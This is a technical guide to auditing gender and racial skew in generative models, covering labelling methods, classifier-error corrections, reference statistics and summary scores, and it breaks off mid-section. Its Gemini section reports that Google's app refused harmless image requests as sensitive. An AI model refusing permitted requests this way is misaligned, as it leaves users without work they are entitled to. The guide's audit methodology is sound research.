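| Method | What it detects | How it fails | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | "He", "she" or "they" in the text | The pronoun belongs to someone else, or "they" means several people | Read a sample and confirm whom each pronoun refers to |
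| Coreference resolution | Which names, nouns and pronouns refer to the same character | The software guesses from stereotypes when a sentence is ambiguous | Swap "he" and "she" and see whether the links change |
| Names | The gender or ethnic group most common among people with that name | Usage varies by country, and many groups share names | Compare with pronouns in stories that have both |
| Honorifics | "Mr", "Ms" or "Mx" | "Dr" and "Professor" leave gender open | Count how many characters have an informative title |
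| Language-model judge | Any clue, including indirect ones | The judge fills gaps with a guess | Remove all clues and see whether it answers "not stated" |

If a story about an engineer includes the sentence "The engineer thanked the nurse because she had stayed late," a simple pronoun search may count a female engineer. Coreference software should link "she" to the nurse, but it may do so because nurses in its training data are usually women. If the sentence said "he", the same software might link the pronoun to the engineer, and its labels would then make the stories look more stereotypical than they are.

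Names indicate gender reasonably well within one country but poorly across countries. Andrea, for example, is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in Germany. Names are weaker evidence of race, since Black and white Americans share many surnames. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) shows mathematically that such labelling mistakes move people into the wrong categories in a systematic pattern, rather than just adding noise, and so change any difference measured between the groups.

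The risk that judges will guess a label is particularly high for age, because most of Sojib and colleagues' stories didn't state it. An auditor should report labels stated in the output separately from those the judge inferred.

### Ambiguous faces and missing genders

A labeller with only two gender options assigns one to everyone. Suppose viewers look at 100 pictures and see 40 men, 40 women and 20 people whose gender they can't tell. If a two-option classifier labels 15 of those 20 as men, it reports 55 men and 45 women. The skew comes entirely from the classifier, and the results don't show that 20 people were ambiguous.

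Discarding unclear cases also hides how often they occur. The pipeline in *BiasIG* (2026) queries its vision-language model again after an "unknown" answer and drops the picture if the answer is still "unknown". In the BLIP-2 study, three annotators could answer "unsure", but if any of them did, or if they disagreed, the researchers regenerated the picture until all three chose the same gender. The resulting labels are clean, but a model that draws many androgynous people gets the same result as one that draws none.

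It is better to keep "unclear" as a third category and report a range. In the example above, women make up between 40% and 60% of the set, depending on how many of the unclear pictures show women. Text needs a separate count for "not stated", since many stories don't state a character's gender.

A third category still doesn't measure how often a model depicts non-binary people, because they have no single appearance and an androgynous face may belong to a man or a woman. A character in a story can be described as non-binary, but a portrait usually doesn't show whether its subject is. Another objection to binary labels is ethical. An audit that sorts faces into exactly two genders can itself do representational harm, of a kind that Katzman and colleagues call reifying.

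### Correcting for classifier error

Two error rates determine how far a measured share is from the true one. Sensitivity is the fraction of a group's members that the labeller identifies as members. Specificity is the fraction of non-members that it correctly leaves out. The observed share combines the members it found with the non-members it included by mistake:

observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

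Solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges, and *AuAu* (2026) uses it for a judge that screens text for authoritarian content.

If a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 labels 20% of outputs as members of a group, the corrected share is 0.18/0.88, or 20.5%. The correction is small because missed members and false positives nearly cancel out. If the classifier labels 2% as members, the corrected share is 0/0.88, or zero. A thousand outputs with no members of the group would produce about 20 false positives, so every one of those labels may be wrong. An observed share below 2% gives a negative corrected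 share, which auditors usually replace with zero.

With these rates, the errors cancel exactly when a group's true share is 16.7%. The raw count overstates groups rarer than this and understates more common ones. Classifier error can therefore hide the fact that a small minority is nearly absent from the outputs.

A classifier can be accurate overall and still often be wrong when it assigns a rare label. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) lists a pale-skin classifier with 95.8% accuracy, but only 50.7% of the faces it labels as pale are pale. The published figures imply that about 4.3% of the faces were pale, so a program that never gave this label would have been almost as accurate.

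A corrected share of zero doesn't prove that the group is absent, because the error rates are estimates too. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that accounts for this uncertainty. Suppose the auditor labelled 1,000 outputs with the classifier and estimated its error rates from 100 members and 100 non-members. For the observed 2%, the interval's upper limit would be about 2.9%. Checking 1,000 non-members instead of 100 would reduce it to about 1.5%. For a rare group, most of the checking should therefore go to non-members, because they produce the false positives.

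The classifier isn't always necessary. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) points out that a random sample labelled by hand already gives an unbiased estimate, and that adding a classifier narrows the interval for the same amount of human work. For a few hundred pictures, labelling everything by hand is simpler.

### CLEAM and later corrections

Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, brought this kind of correction to image generators. They call their method CLEAM, short for Classifier Error-Aware Measurement. The auditor runs the classifier on many batches of images, typically 30 batches of 400, and averages the reported share. If α₀ is the classifier's accuracy on women and α₁ its accuracy on men, the corrected share of women is

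(average reported share − (1 − α₁)) / (α₀ − (1 − α₁))

This is the formula above in different notation, with α₀ as the sensitivity and α₁ as the specificity. The variation between batches gives the confidence interval.

To test CLEAM, Teo and colleagues had crowd workers label about 9,000 faces from each of two older generators that work without prompts. The workers labelled 64.2% of the faces from one, StyleGAN2, as women. A classifier with about 97% average accuracy put the share at 61.0%, which CLEAM corrected to 63.8%. A less accurate classifier put it at 53.2%, which would have made the generator look nearly balanced, and CLEAM corrected that to 63.6%.

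Teo and colleagues also note that the improvements reported for some earlier methods of making generators fairer, 0.3% to 2.4%, were smaller than the measurement errors they found. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because if the classifier makes the same errors before and after a change to the generator, much of the error cancels out of the difference. But the classifier's error rates may change along with the pictures.

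CLEAM treats the classifier's accuracy as exactly known, whereas Lee and colleagues' interval allows for error in that estimate. CLEAM also handles only two groups. For more than two, *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) describes a correction that uses a table of how often the classifier mistakes each group for each of the others. The auditor uses the table to solve for the true shares that would produce the observed ones.

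The third limitation is the most serious. Teo and colleagues measured their classifiers' accuracy on real photographs and found that it carried over well to their generated images. Doh and colleagues' results show that it may not carry over even from one generator to another. An auditor might measure DeepFace's error rates on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and use them to correct results for version 2.1. If both models generate equal numbers of men and women, the corrected figures would be 50% women for the newer model and 34% for the older one, and the audit would wrongly report an improvement.

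Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case in which a language model grading exam answers had different error rates for the two models it graded. On biology questions, the judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for one model's answers and 1.38 for the other's, where 1 is no better than chance. Correcting both models' scores with one model's error rates produced a confident ranking in the wrong order. Using the wrong error rates causes larger errors when the judge is poor, because the correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is then close to zero. An auditor who compares image models should therefore hand-label a sample from each.

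### Measuring skew without labelling anyone

Luccioni and colleagues designed *Stable Bias* to avoid assigning a gender or ethnicity to any generated person. They audited DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2 in four steps:

1. They wrote 68 prompts that combined 17 ethnicity options with "man", "woman", "non-binary person" or just "person", all shown at work. These produced 2,040 reference images.
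2. A vision-language model turned each image into a list of numbers that summarised the person's appearance.
3. Software sorted the reference images into 24 clusters of similar appearance, without using the words in the prompts.
4. The researchers generated portraits for 146 occupations from neutral prompts and assigned each portrait to the cluster it resembled most.

The result is a distribution of portraits across clusters. The largest cluster contained 40.1% of the occupation portraits, and its reference images came mostly from prompts for White people that said "man" or didn't specify gender. The four main clusters in which "woman" was a leading prompt word together contained 25.5%.

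To compare the models with the US workforce, Luccioni and colleagues divided the occupations into five groups by their actual share of women. The table shows the percentage of portraits in clusters where "woman" was one of the two most common gender terms.

| Occupations | Women in workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest women | 7.5 | 8.5 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
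| Second fifth | 26.5 | 15.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| Middle fifth | 47.1 | 32.2 | 23.1 | 6.0 |
| Fourth fifth | 68.4 | 54.3 | 46.3 | 21.6 |
| Most women | 86.8 | 83.0 | 78.3 | 56.3 |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 came close to the workforce share at both extremes but fell below it in mixed occupations, while DALL-E 2 fell below it everywhere. In a similar calculation for the word "Black", between 3.4% and 5.3% of DALL-E 2's portraits were in the matching clusters, with no clear trend across the five groups, although the share of Black workers rose from 4.7% to 22.1%.

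These percentages come from clusters of images, so they are not shares of women or Black people. One "woman" cluster also contained many images from prompts for non-binary people, and a portrait that most viewers would take for a woman can be assigned to a "man" cluster. The gap between 47.1% and 32.2% may therefore come partly from the clustering. The gap between DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.4 is better evidence, because images from both models were assigned to the same clusters. The researchers also had to reintroduce group words to make the comparison, and different rules for choosing the clusters would have given different numbers.

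The method also can't correct for labelling errors, because calculating sensitivity and specificity requires a correct label for each picture, and there is none here. The clusters also depend on how the image models draw each identity when prompted for it. If a model draws every Indigenous person in a feathered headdress, an Indigenous accountant in a suit will probably fall in a different cluster.

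In a separate analysis, Luccioni and colleagues used a program to caption the pictures and counted the gendered words. They chose open-ended captions to avoid imposing their own categories, but about 98% of the captions still contained a gendered word such as "man" or "woman". Fewer than 1% used a neutral word such as "person", and none contained "non-binary".

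## Choosing what to compare the outputs with

Suppose an auditor asks an image model for pictures of doctors, and 60% of the people in them are women. The skew depends on the reference distribution, and the table compares the 60% with six possible references. Most of the figures come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the sex and race of workers in several hundred occupations.

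| Reference | Women in the reference | Skew of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | +10 points |
| All US workers, 2025 | 47.1% | +13 points |
| US physicians, 2025 | 41.7% | +18 points |
| US physicians and surgeons, 2011 | 34% | +26 points |
| A stereotype rating of 5 out of 7 | 33% | +27 points |
| US surgeons, 2025 | 25.9% | +34 points |

The 2025 figure for physicians leaves out surgeons, radiologists and emergency physicians, whom the agency lists separately. The 2011 figure is from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Women as a percent of total employed in selected occupations, 2011* (2012).

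This model shows more women than any of the six references, but the skew is more than three times as large in the last row as in the first. For a less extreme model, even the direction of the skew depends on the reference. A model that shows 40% women would be ten points below equal shares, roughly level with physicians, and 14 points above surgeons.

The rating of 5 is only an illustration. In studies of stereotypes, people rate how strongly they associate a job with men or women. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, took ratings that Kennison and Trofe published in 2003, on a scale from 1 (female) to 7 (male), and converted them to percentages:

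male association = (rating − 1)/6 × 100%

A rating of 5 becomes 67% male, or 33% female.

### What each reference can answer

Comparing the outputs with an equal share for each group shows whether a model favours one group over another. This target needs no outside data and is the same in every country. With two gender categories it is 50% each, but for race it depends on the list of categories. *Newer Is Not Fairer* sorts faces into six racial groups, so an equal share would be 16.7% each. If the researchers had merged the six groups into four, the target would have risen to 25% without any change in the pictures.

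A national or world population suits prompts that name no role, such as "a person" or "someone walking a dog", but works badly for prompts that name a job. Asian people were 7.5% of all US workers in 2025 but 39.8% of software developers. If an auditor compared a model's software developers with the whole workforce, a model that matched the real share of developers exactly would appear to over-represent Asian people by 32 percentage points. A service with users all over the world also has no obvious national population to use.

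Comparing outputs with workforce statistics for the occupation shows whether a model exaggerates existing demographic divisions between jobs, but not whether those divisions are fair.

Stereotype ratings help separate what people believe about a job from who does it. Across the 106 occupations that Chen and colleagues matched to both sources, the median was 47.3% male in the US workforce and 56.5% male in the ratings. A model whose outputs are closer to the ratings than to the workforce has probably learned the stereotype. However, the rating percentages are converted from scores that measure the strength of an association, so someone who rates doctors 5 doesn't necessarily think that two thirds of them are men. Comparing the order of the occupations avoids this problem, since the order is the same however the ratings are converted.

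Auditors can also give people the same prompt they give the model, as Finkley and colleagues did for their animal stories. This shows whether the model stereotypes more than human writers do. The result depends on who the writers are, and a model that matches them may simply share their stereotypes.

Developers who want to know whether an update helped will naturally compare the new model with an earlier one, but this can make the new version look better than it is. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium was on average 29.1 points away from an even gender split, which was closer than Stable Diffusion XL (32.5) but slightly further than the much older Stable Diffusion 1.5 (28.9).

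### Matching prompts to labour statistics

Official statistics can be hard to use as a reference because the words in a prompt often don't match the categories that statisticians use. For "cleaner", US statistics separate janitors and building cleaners, whom *Newer Is Not Fairer* lists as about 29% female, from maids and housekeeping cleaners, at about 89%. The researchers used 46%, which they describe as a weighted average. Their models showed 8% to 20% women, which is too few by either standard, at 9 to 21 percentage points below the figure for janitors and 69 to 81 below the figure for maids. But if a model showed 60% women, an auditor could report 31 points too many or 29 too few, depending on the category chosen.

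The average is also uncertain. In 2025, women were 36.2% of the 2.3 million janitors and 86.4% of the 1.4 million maids, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Weighting those figures by the number of workers gives an average of 55%, not 46%.

A table on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data, avoids averaging by matching one category to the prompt word "janitor" and the other to "maid". But "maid" usually means a woman, so that prompt is no longer gender-neutral. The same table lists both "waiter" and "waitress" for a single category.

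The job category used for "scientist" covers very different fields and also includes technicians. Women held 49.4% of US jobs in life, physical and social science in 2025, but they were 31.1% of chemists and materials scientists and 71.3% of the largest group of psychologists. The models in *Newer Is Not Fairer* showed 1% to 18% women among scientists. That is 30 to 47 points below the 48% that the paper used, but only 13 to 30 points below the share for chemists, which may be the better comparison if most of the pictures show someone holding a flask. "Teacher" covers an even wider range, from 52.3% women in colleges and universities to 97.1% in preschools and kindergartens. "Babysitter" has no category, so the paper used childcare workers instead.

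Kay and colleagues dealt with this by dropping difficult occupations. They left out combined categories, such as "Musicians, singers, and related workers", and jobs with gendered names, such as tailor and seamstress. When a category needed interpretation, all three researchers had to agree on the search term. This left 96 occupations. Problems with the pictures, such as a search for "dishwasher" finding mostly machines, reduced the number to 45. The 45 had a similar spread of gender shares to the full list of 535, but an audit that uses only easily matched jobs can't support claims about the others.

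Race is harder to match than gender. In US statistics, Hispanic people can be of any race, so one person may count as both White and Hispanic. Among maids and housekeeping cleaners, 74.7% are White, 15.0% Black, 5.4% Asian and 49.8% Hispanic, a total of about 145%. Many labelling methods give each person only one label. If a model depicted maids in exactly these proportions but the auditor labelled every Hispanic maid only as Hispanic, the White share could fall to as little as 24.9%. The auditor would then report a shortfall of about 50 points that came entirely from the labels.

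Allowing several labels doesn't fully solve this. *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) let language models assign more than one race to each invented worker, but workers with more than one race were much rarer in the outputs than in the official statistics. The researchers also could not compare the share of Black women in each occupation with official figures, because the published tables report the shares of women and of each racial group separately.

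Figures for small occupations are unreliable or missing. The 2025 table gives no percentages for groups of fewer than 50,000 workers, so it has none for radiologists or fashion models. Just above that limit, the figures can change sharply. *Newer Is Not Fairer* uses 2023 data in which 34% of judges are women, while the 2025 table gives 50.5%. The share is unlikely to have risen that much in two years, so sampling error or a difference in categories is a more likely explanation.

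The statistics also describe one country at one time. If the prompt doesn't mention a country, auditors have no reason to prefer one country's figures to another's. Van der Linden and colleagues avoided the problem by adding "in the United States" to every prompt. Auditors who want to leave the country out of the prompt should give the country, year and exact category for each reference figure, and publish the model's raw shares so that others can compare them with other figures.

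### The bias amplification paradox

Comparing outputs with the training data shows whether a model copied a skew or made it worse. This helps developers decide whether to look for the cause in the data or in how the model learns or generates images. The comparison is easy to get wrong, as Seshadri, Singh and Elazar found with two early versions of Stable Diffusion (*The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, 2023).

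They defined amplification for an occupation as

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T is the percentage in the training images. If 25% of the engineers in the training images are women, but only 10% of the generated ones are, amplification is 40 − 25 = 15 points.

For each of 62 occupations, the researchers wrote four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and generated 500 images from each. They also took 500 random training images whose captions named the occupation, and used CLIP to label gender in both sets. On average, Stable Diffusion 1.4 appeared to amplify the skew in its training data by 12.57 points.

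But the prompts never mentioned gender, while 59.5% of the captions did. People tend to mention gender when it is unexpected, and the captions included a gender word for 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. Suppose a training set has 100 mechanics, 20 of them women. At those rates, removing the captions with gender words leaves about six women and 56 men, so the share of women falls from 20% to about 10%. A model that learned what "mechanic" means from the remaining captions would draw about 10% women when the prompt didn't mention gender. Compared with the full training set, it would seem to have amplified the skew, although it had copied the part of its data that resembles the prompt.

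A word could also have different meanings in the training captions and the prompts. Training captions with the word "president" included presidents of companies and a cricket board, but the prompts mostly produced images of a head of state. To correct for this, Seshadri and colleagues used a language model to find the 500 captions most similar to each prompt. They also tried using the original captions as prompts. The table shows how the result for Stable Diffusion 1.4 changed.

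| Comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| Any caption that names the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
| Captions used as prompts | 0.68 |
| Captions without gender words used as prompts | 2.05 |

About two thirds of the apparent amplification disappears when the captions resemble the prompts. The 0.68 figure is less impressive than it looks, because most of those prompts state a gender and the outputs nearly always matched it. The 2.05 figure is more informative because it comes from prompts that didn't specify a gender.

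Some amplification may be real. With similar captions and no gender words, amplification was still statistically different from zero for two of the four prompts, and it remained at 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of" an occupation. The averages cover only occupations that leaned towards the same gender in the training data and the outputs.

This correction changes little for users. Someone who types "engineer" still gets women in 10% of the images, whether the model copied that figure from its training data or amplified a milder skew. Seshadri and colleagues similarly note that comparing outputs with the training data shows whether the model reflects its data, while comparing them with real-world statistics shows how well the data and the model together reflect reality. Their finding mainly helps in choosing a remedy, and they suggest that rewriting captions to look more like users' prompts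 could reduce amplification. Outsiders can compare a model's outputs with its training data only if that data is public.

### What the outputs should look like

None of these references settles what a model ought to show. Kay and colleagues set out three possible policies for image search, which they call models of representation:

- The stereotype model exaggerates the gender imbalance in each job.
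- The reality model matches the workforce.
- The balanced model shows men and women in equal or nearly equal numbers.

The researchers did not choose between the options. In a 2015 University of Washington news release, Munson, one of the researchers, hoped designers would at least choose deliberately, aware of the consequences.

Hardly anyone defends the stereotype model as a goal. The raters in Kay and colleagues' study preferred pictures that matched the stereotype, but such pictures would give people a less accurate view of the job and strengthen the stereotype. The serious dispute is over whether outputs should match reality, be balanced, or meet a standard that depends on the prompt.

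The best argument for comparing outputs with reality is that a set of pictures can misinform people. Women were 5.1% of US firefighters in 2025. If half the firefighters in a model's pictures were women, viewers might conclude that the job was no longer segregated, which would make the problem harder to see. Accuracy matters even more when people use the outputs as data. Van der Linden and colleagues point out that designers and product developers now use language models to invent populations of users, and a team relying on such a population would want it to resemble the real one.

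Kay and colleagues also gave a practical argument for the reality model. Image search results for a job that was half female showed about 45% women, so matching the workforce would require only a small correction. This argument doesn't apply to the image generators in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, which showed 20 to 31 percentage points fewer women than the workforce on average.

The main objection to matching the workforce is that the model also repeats the effects of past exclusion. Van der Linden and colleagues warn that this can make inequality look natural, and they treat labour statistics as a description, not an ideal. Matching the workforce can also give individual users a wrong impression of it. If 5.1% of a model's firefighters were women, 81% of users who received four pictures would see only men (0.949^4) and would learn that firefighters are men.

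Supporters of equal shares can answer the charge of inaccuracy by pointing out that someone who requests "a firefighter" is asking for an example. Some firefighters are women, so a picture of a woman is accurate. With equal shares, nobody has to decide which country's or year's figures the model should match, and users from the smaller group regularly see someone like themselves. Kay and colleagues add that regular exposure might weaken the stereotype over time, although their experiment measured only a small, immediate effect.

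Equal shares may make users think the results are worse. Kay and colleagues expected this to be manageable if the pictures of women looked as professional as those of men, which was often not the case in image search. They also thought that people's expectations might adapt. More basically, equal shares have no clear meaning for race or for tiny minorities of the population.

The choice between real-world proportions and equal shares depends partly on what the outputs are for. Real-world proportions are the better target for a simulated population, because its users will draw conclusions from them. The case for equal shares is stronger for illustrations, since most people see only a few pictures and don't treat them as statistics.

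### Gemini and historical prompts

The failure of Google's Gemini app in February 2024 was a public example of this dispute. Google paused the app's generation of images of people about three weeks after introducing the image feature, which used its Imagen 2 model. Besides the Black Nazi soldiers, users objected to pictures of Black Vikings and to the app's apparent refusal to create images of white people, Gizmodo reported. Critics, including Elon Musk, called the company "woke", according to *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024).

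Raghavan, the senior vice president who wrote Google's explanation, described a second fault besides the tuning for a range of people. The app had become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive.

Raghavan's explanation also says that someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably wants to see more than one ethnicity, while someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what they asked for. This is the argument for following context, and the example of the Nazi soldiers supports it. It would be absurd to compare the outputs for that prompt with equal shares or with the present-day population of Germany or the world. A supporter of the reality model could also accept the example, provided that the reference came from the right period.

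The episode is therefore strong evidence against applying one set of shares to every prompt, but only weak evidence against equal shares for "an engineer" or "a firefighter", because none of the pictures in a varied set of present-day firefighters is false. Van der Linden and colleagues conclude more broadly from the episode that over-representing a group can distort its portrayal, just as leaving it out can.

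To follow context, someone has to decide which prompts have a fixed answer, and many are unclear. A Viking in a school textbook should probably look different from a Viking in a fantasy game, but both users might type the same words. Following context also leaves open what mix of people ordinary prompts should produce. Raghavan wrote that users may want a range of football players, but gave no proportions, so a developer still has to choose among equal shares, the players in some league and the population of some country.

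Historical prompts also need a different test. A single picture of a Black Nazi soldier can be wrong, so a reviewer can find this failure by checking images one at a time. Auditors should score such prompts for accuracy and keep them out of the average skew, where a varied set of soldiers might count as a success. They should also count refusals separately, because a refused request produces no picture to label. To find the fault users complained about, an auditor would have to send matched requests, such as "a white teacher" and "a Black teacher", and compare how often the app refused each one.

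## Turning counts into scores

An audit of 50 occupations produces 50 shares for each group, and most readers want one or two numbers. Every score discards some information, so models with opposite faults can get the same result. Imagine four occupations in which the reference shares of women are 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and three models:

- an exaggerating model, which shows 0%, 20%, 80% and 100% women
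- a shifted model, which shows 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%
- a flattened model, which shows 48%, 49%, 51% and 52%

The table gives their results on the scores that this section defines.

| Score | Exaggerating | Shifted | Flattened | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average signed gap (points) | 0 | +20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average absolute gap (points) | 20 | 20 | 18.5 | 0 |
| Rank correlation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
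| Slope | 1.8 | 1 | 0.07 | 1 |
| Average entropy (bits) | 0.36 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Average share of the most common gender | 90% | 75% | 51.5% | 70% |

### Signed and absolute gaps

If mᵢ is the share of women in a model's outputs for occupation i, rᵢ is the reference share and k is the number of occupations, then

average signed gap = (1/k) · Σ (mᵢ − rᵢ)

average absolute gap = (1/k) · Σ |mᵢ − rᵢ|

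The signed gap shows which gender the model favours overall, but gaps in opposite directions cancel out. The exaggerating model has gaps of −20, −20, +20 and +20 points, which average zero. By this score the model is fair, even though it shows no women in one job and no men in another.

The absolute gap prevents this cancellation but does not show the direction of the difference. It is 20 points for both the exaggerating and the shifted model, and nearly as large for the flattened model, which shows almost equal numbers of men and women in every job.

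*Newer Is Not Fairer* reports both kinds of score for the same images. From Stable Diffusion 1.5 to Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the average shortfall of women against the US workforce fell by about a quarter, from 27.1 to 20.4 points, while the average distance from an even split barely changed. Part of this difference arises because the two scores use different references. The published figures also imply that women rose from about 40% to 55% of the images for historically female jobs but stayed at roughly 5% to 7% for historically male ones. Both scores are accurate summaries, but neither shows that the change was confined to historically female jobs.

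Absolute gaps also have a built-in error, because they count chance differences in either direction as skew. A perfectly balanced model would show an average gap of about 4 percentage points from an even split with 100 images per job, and about 12 with ten. Absolute gaps from audits with different sample sizes therefore can't be compared directly.

The same problem affects the prompt sensitivity index in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, which is the standard deviation of the male share across five wordings. The index rose from 9.6 points for the oldest model to 13.3 for the newest, but each wording had only 20 images. If the true split is even and the samples are independent, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 11 points. The index is therefore weak evidence that newer models respond more to wording.

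### Total variation distance

With more than two groups, an auditor can use the total variation distance. If p_g is the output share of group g and r_g is its reference share, the distance is

TVD = ½ · Σ |p_g − r_g|

Total variation distance is the fraction of outputs that would have to show someone from a different group for the shares to match the reference. With two groups, it equals the absolute gap between either group's share and its reference share.

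The distance doesn't show which groups are underrepresented, or whether any are missing entirely. Suppose the reference shares of four groups are 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%. One model shows them at 80%, 10%, 5% and 5%, which halves the share of each of the three smaller groups. Another shows them at 80%, 20%, 0% and 0%, which leaves out the last two groups. Both models have a distance of 20 points.

Wei and colleagues also used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ r_g · log(r_g/p_g), which rises sharply as a group in the reference disappears from the outputs. It becomes infinite if the group never appears, as happened with Black faces in 1,000 neutral portraits from the image model SANA. A single Black face would have made it finite, so the score is unstable for rare groups. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids infinite values by comparing each distribution with the average of the two.

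### Entropy and the most common group

Shannon entropy measures how evenly the outputs are spread across groups:

H = −Σ p_g · log₂ p_g

With two groups, a 50/50 split has an entropy of 1 bit, a 90/10 split has 0.47, a 99/1 split has 0.08, and a model that always shows the same gender has zero. The maximum for four groups is 2 bits. Entropy ignores which group is which, so a model that shows 77% women has the same entropy as a workforce that is 23% women. High entropy also doesn't imply accuracy, since the flattened model has higher entropy than the reference.

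The share of the most common group is easier to understand than entropy. A value near 100% means modal output, where the model gives the same group nearly every time. With two groups, this share determines the entropy, so reporting both adds no information. With more groups, it doesn't show how the other outputs are divided. Splits of 60/40/0/0 and 60/20/10/10 have the same largest share but entropies of 0.97 and 1.57 bits.

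van der Linden and colleagues calculated both scores for each occupation and compared the entropy with that of the US workforce in the same job. Auditors should do this before averaging. Pooling Qwen-Image's surgeons and nurses, for example, turns an entropy of zero in each job into a perfect 1 bit.

### Rank correlation

Rank correlation tests whether a model puts the occupations in the same order as the reference, from fewest women to most. Chen and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of occupations:

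τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's tau compares two rankings and ranges from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, had a tau of 0.66 with the US workforce and 0.74 with people's stereotype ratings, even though its average share of men was 14 percentage points below the workforce figure.

Rank correlation ignores the overall level and the distances between occupations. All three imaginary models get a perfect 1, including the flattened one, whose occupations differ by at most four points. The score is useful mainly for references such as stereotype ratings, where the order means more than the percentages.

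### Separating shift from exaggeration

A regression can tell the imaginary models apart. The auditor plots each occupation with its reference share on the horizontal axis and the model's share on the vertical axis, then fits the line

mᵢ = c + α + β · (rᵢ − c)

Here c is a reference share that the auditor chooses as the centre. The intercept α, or shift, is how far the line is above or below the reference at c. The slope β measures exaggeration. A slope above 1 means that differences between occupations are larger in the outputs than in the reference, and a slope below 1 means that they are smaller.

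The usual least-squares formula for the slope is

β = Σ (rᵢ − r̄)(mᵢ − m̄) / Σ (rᵢ − r̄)²

where r̄ and m̄ are averages. In the example, r̄ is 50%, so the reference shares are −30, −10, 10 and 30 points from their average. The exaggerating model's shares are −50, −30, 30 and 50 points from theirs. The slope is 3,600/2,000, or 1.8, and the shift at c = 50% is zero. The shifted model has a slope of 1 and a shift of 20 points.

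Real models can have both faults. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) found that 61.0% of 965 images showed men. That figure combines very different results, with men in 93.0% of images for stereotypically male jobs, 68.3% for neutral ones and 22.5% for stereotypically female ones. Contreras, who works for the company behind the evaluation software, concluded that the models amplify stereotypes.

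The corresponding US workforce shares were 81.1%, 49.8% and 17.0%. A line through the three pairs of averages has a slope of about 1.1 and a shift of 12 points towards men. Most of the gap is therefore a general overrepresentation of men, with only slight exaggeration of the workforce differences. The workforce figures are somewhat uncertain because Contreras used four language models to look them up.

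A straight line works poorly near 0% and 100%. The shifted model already shows 100% women in the job where the reference is 80%, so it could not add 20 points to a job at 90%. Such ceilings can reduce the slope. Using the logarithm of the odds (log-odds) on both axes, as Che and colleagues did, avoids this. Shares of exactly 0% or 100% have no finite log-odds, so the auditor should fit a logistic regression to the counts instead of converting each share to log-odds.

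Kay and colleagues used log-odds for the search results but left the workforce share as a plain proportion, which produces an S-shaped curve that pulls extreme occupations further towards 0% or 100%. This curve fitted their data somewhat better than a version with log-odds on both axes, but the evidence was weak (P = 0.06). Its coefficient is also on a different scale. A coefficient of 4, rather than 1, gives a slope of 1 in the middle of the S-curve, so Van der Linden and colleagues' pooled coefficient of 13.26 for women does not mean thirteenfold exaggeration.

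### Why the sign of a shift can change

Unless the slope is 1, the shift depends on where the auditor places the centre. Moving it from c to c′ changes the shift to

α′ = α + (β − 1) · (c′ − c)

The exaggerating model has no shift at 50% women. At 36% its shift is 0.8 × (−14), or about −11 points, and at 64% it is about +11. So the same outputs can show women as under-represented, over-represented or neither.

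Kay and colleagues placed the centre at 50% women, while van der Linden and colleagues used each group's median workforce share, about 36% for women. The median is a reasonable choice, particularly for race, because there may be few occupations in which half the workforce is Black or half is Asian. But shifts measured at different centres are not comparable.

Weights can change the sign too. Counting each of the two male-dominated jobs in the example twice moves the exaggerating model's average gap from zero to −6.7 points. Adding male-dominated jobs has the same effect, as does weighting jobs by their number of workers if the male-dominated ones employ more people.

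Both choices affect the result in van der Linden and colleagues' audit, where women were over-represented on average but the pooled regression gave a shift of −6.1 points. For Gemini 2.5, one of the four models, an ordinary regression puts women at about 37% at the centre, slightly above the workforce share. The researchers' preferred regression, which gives less weight to occupations with unusual reference shares, puts women at 28%, well below that share.

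The ordinary regression's 95% interval runs from about 27% to 49%, so the direction of the shift is uncertain. The preferred version has a standard error about 50 times smaller, which suggests that it treated every persona as independent even though there were only 41 occupations. An auditor should calculate the interval by resampling whole occupations, and report a shift's direction as uncertain if it changes when other reasonable centres or weights are used.

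### Combinations that separate scores miss

Gender and race can each look balanced while a combination of the two is missing. Suppose a model generates 50 white women and 50 Black men. Half the people are women and half are Black, so both separate scores are perfect, but there are no Black women or white men. If the reference gives each of the four combinations 25%, the total variation distance over combinations is 50 points.

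To find such cases, the auditor can compare a combination's observed share with the product of the separate shares:

expected share of Black women = share of women × share of Black people

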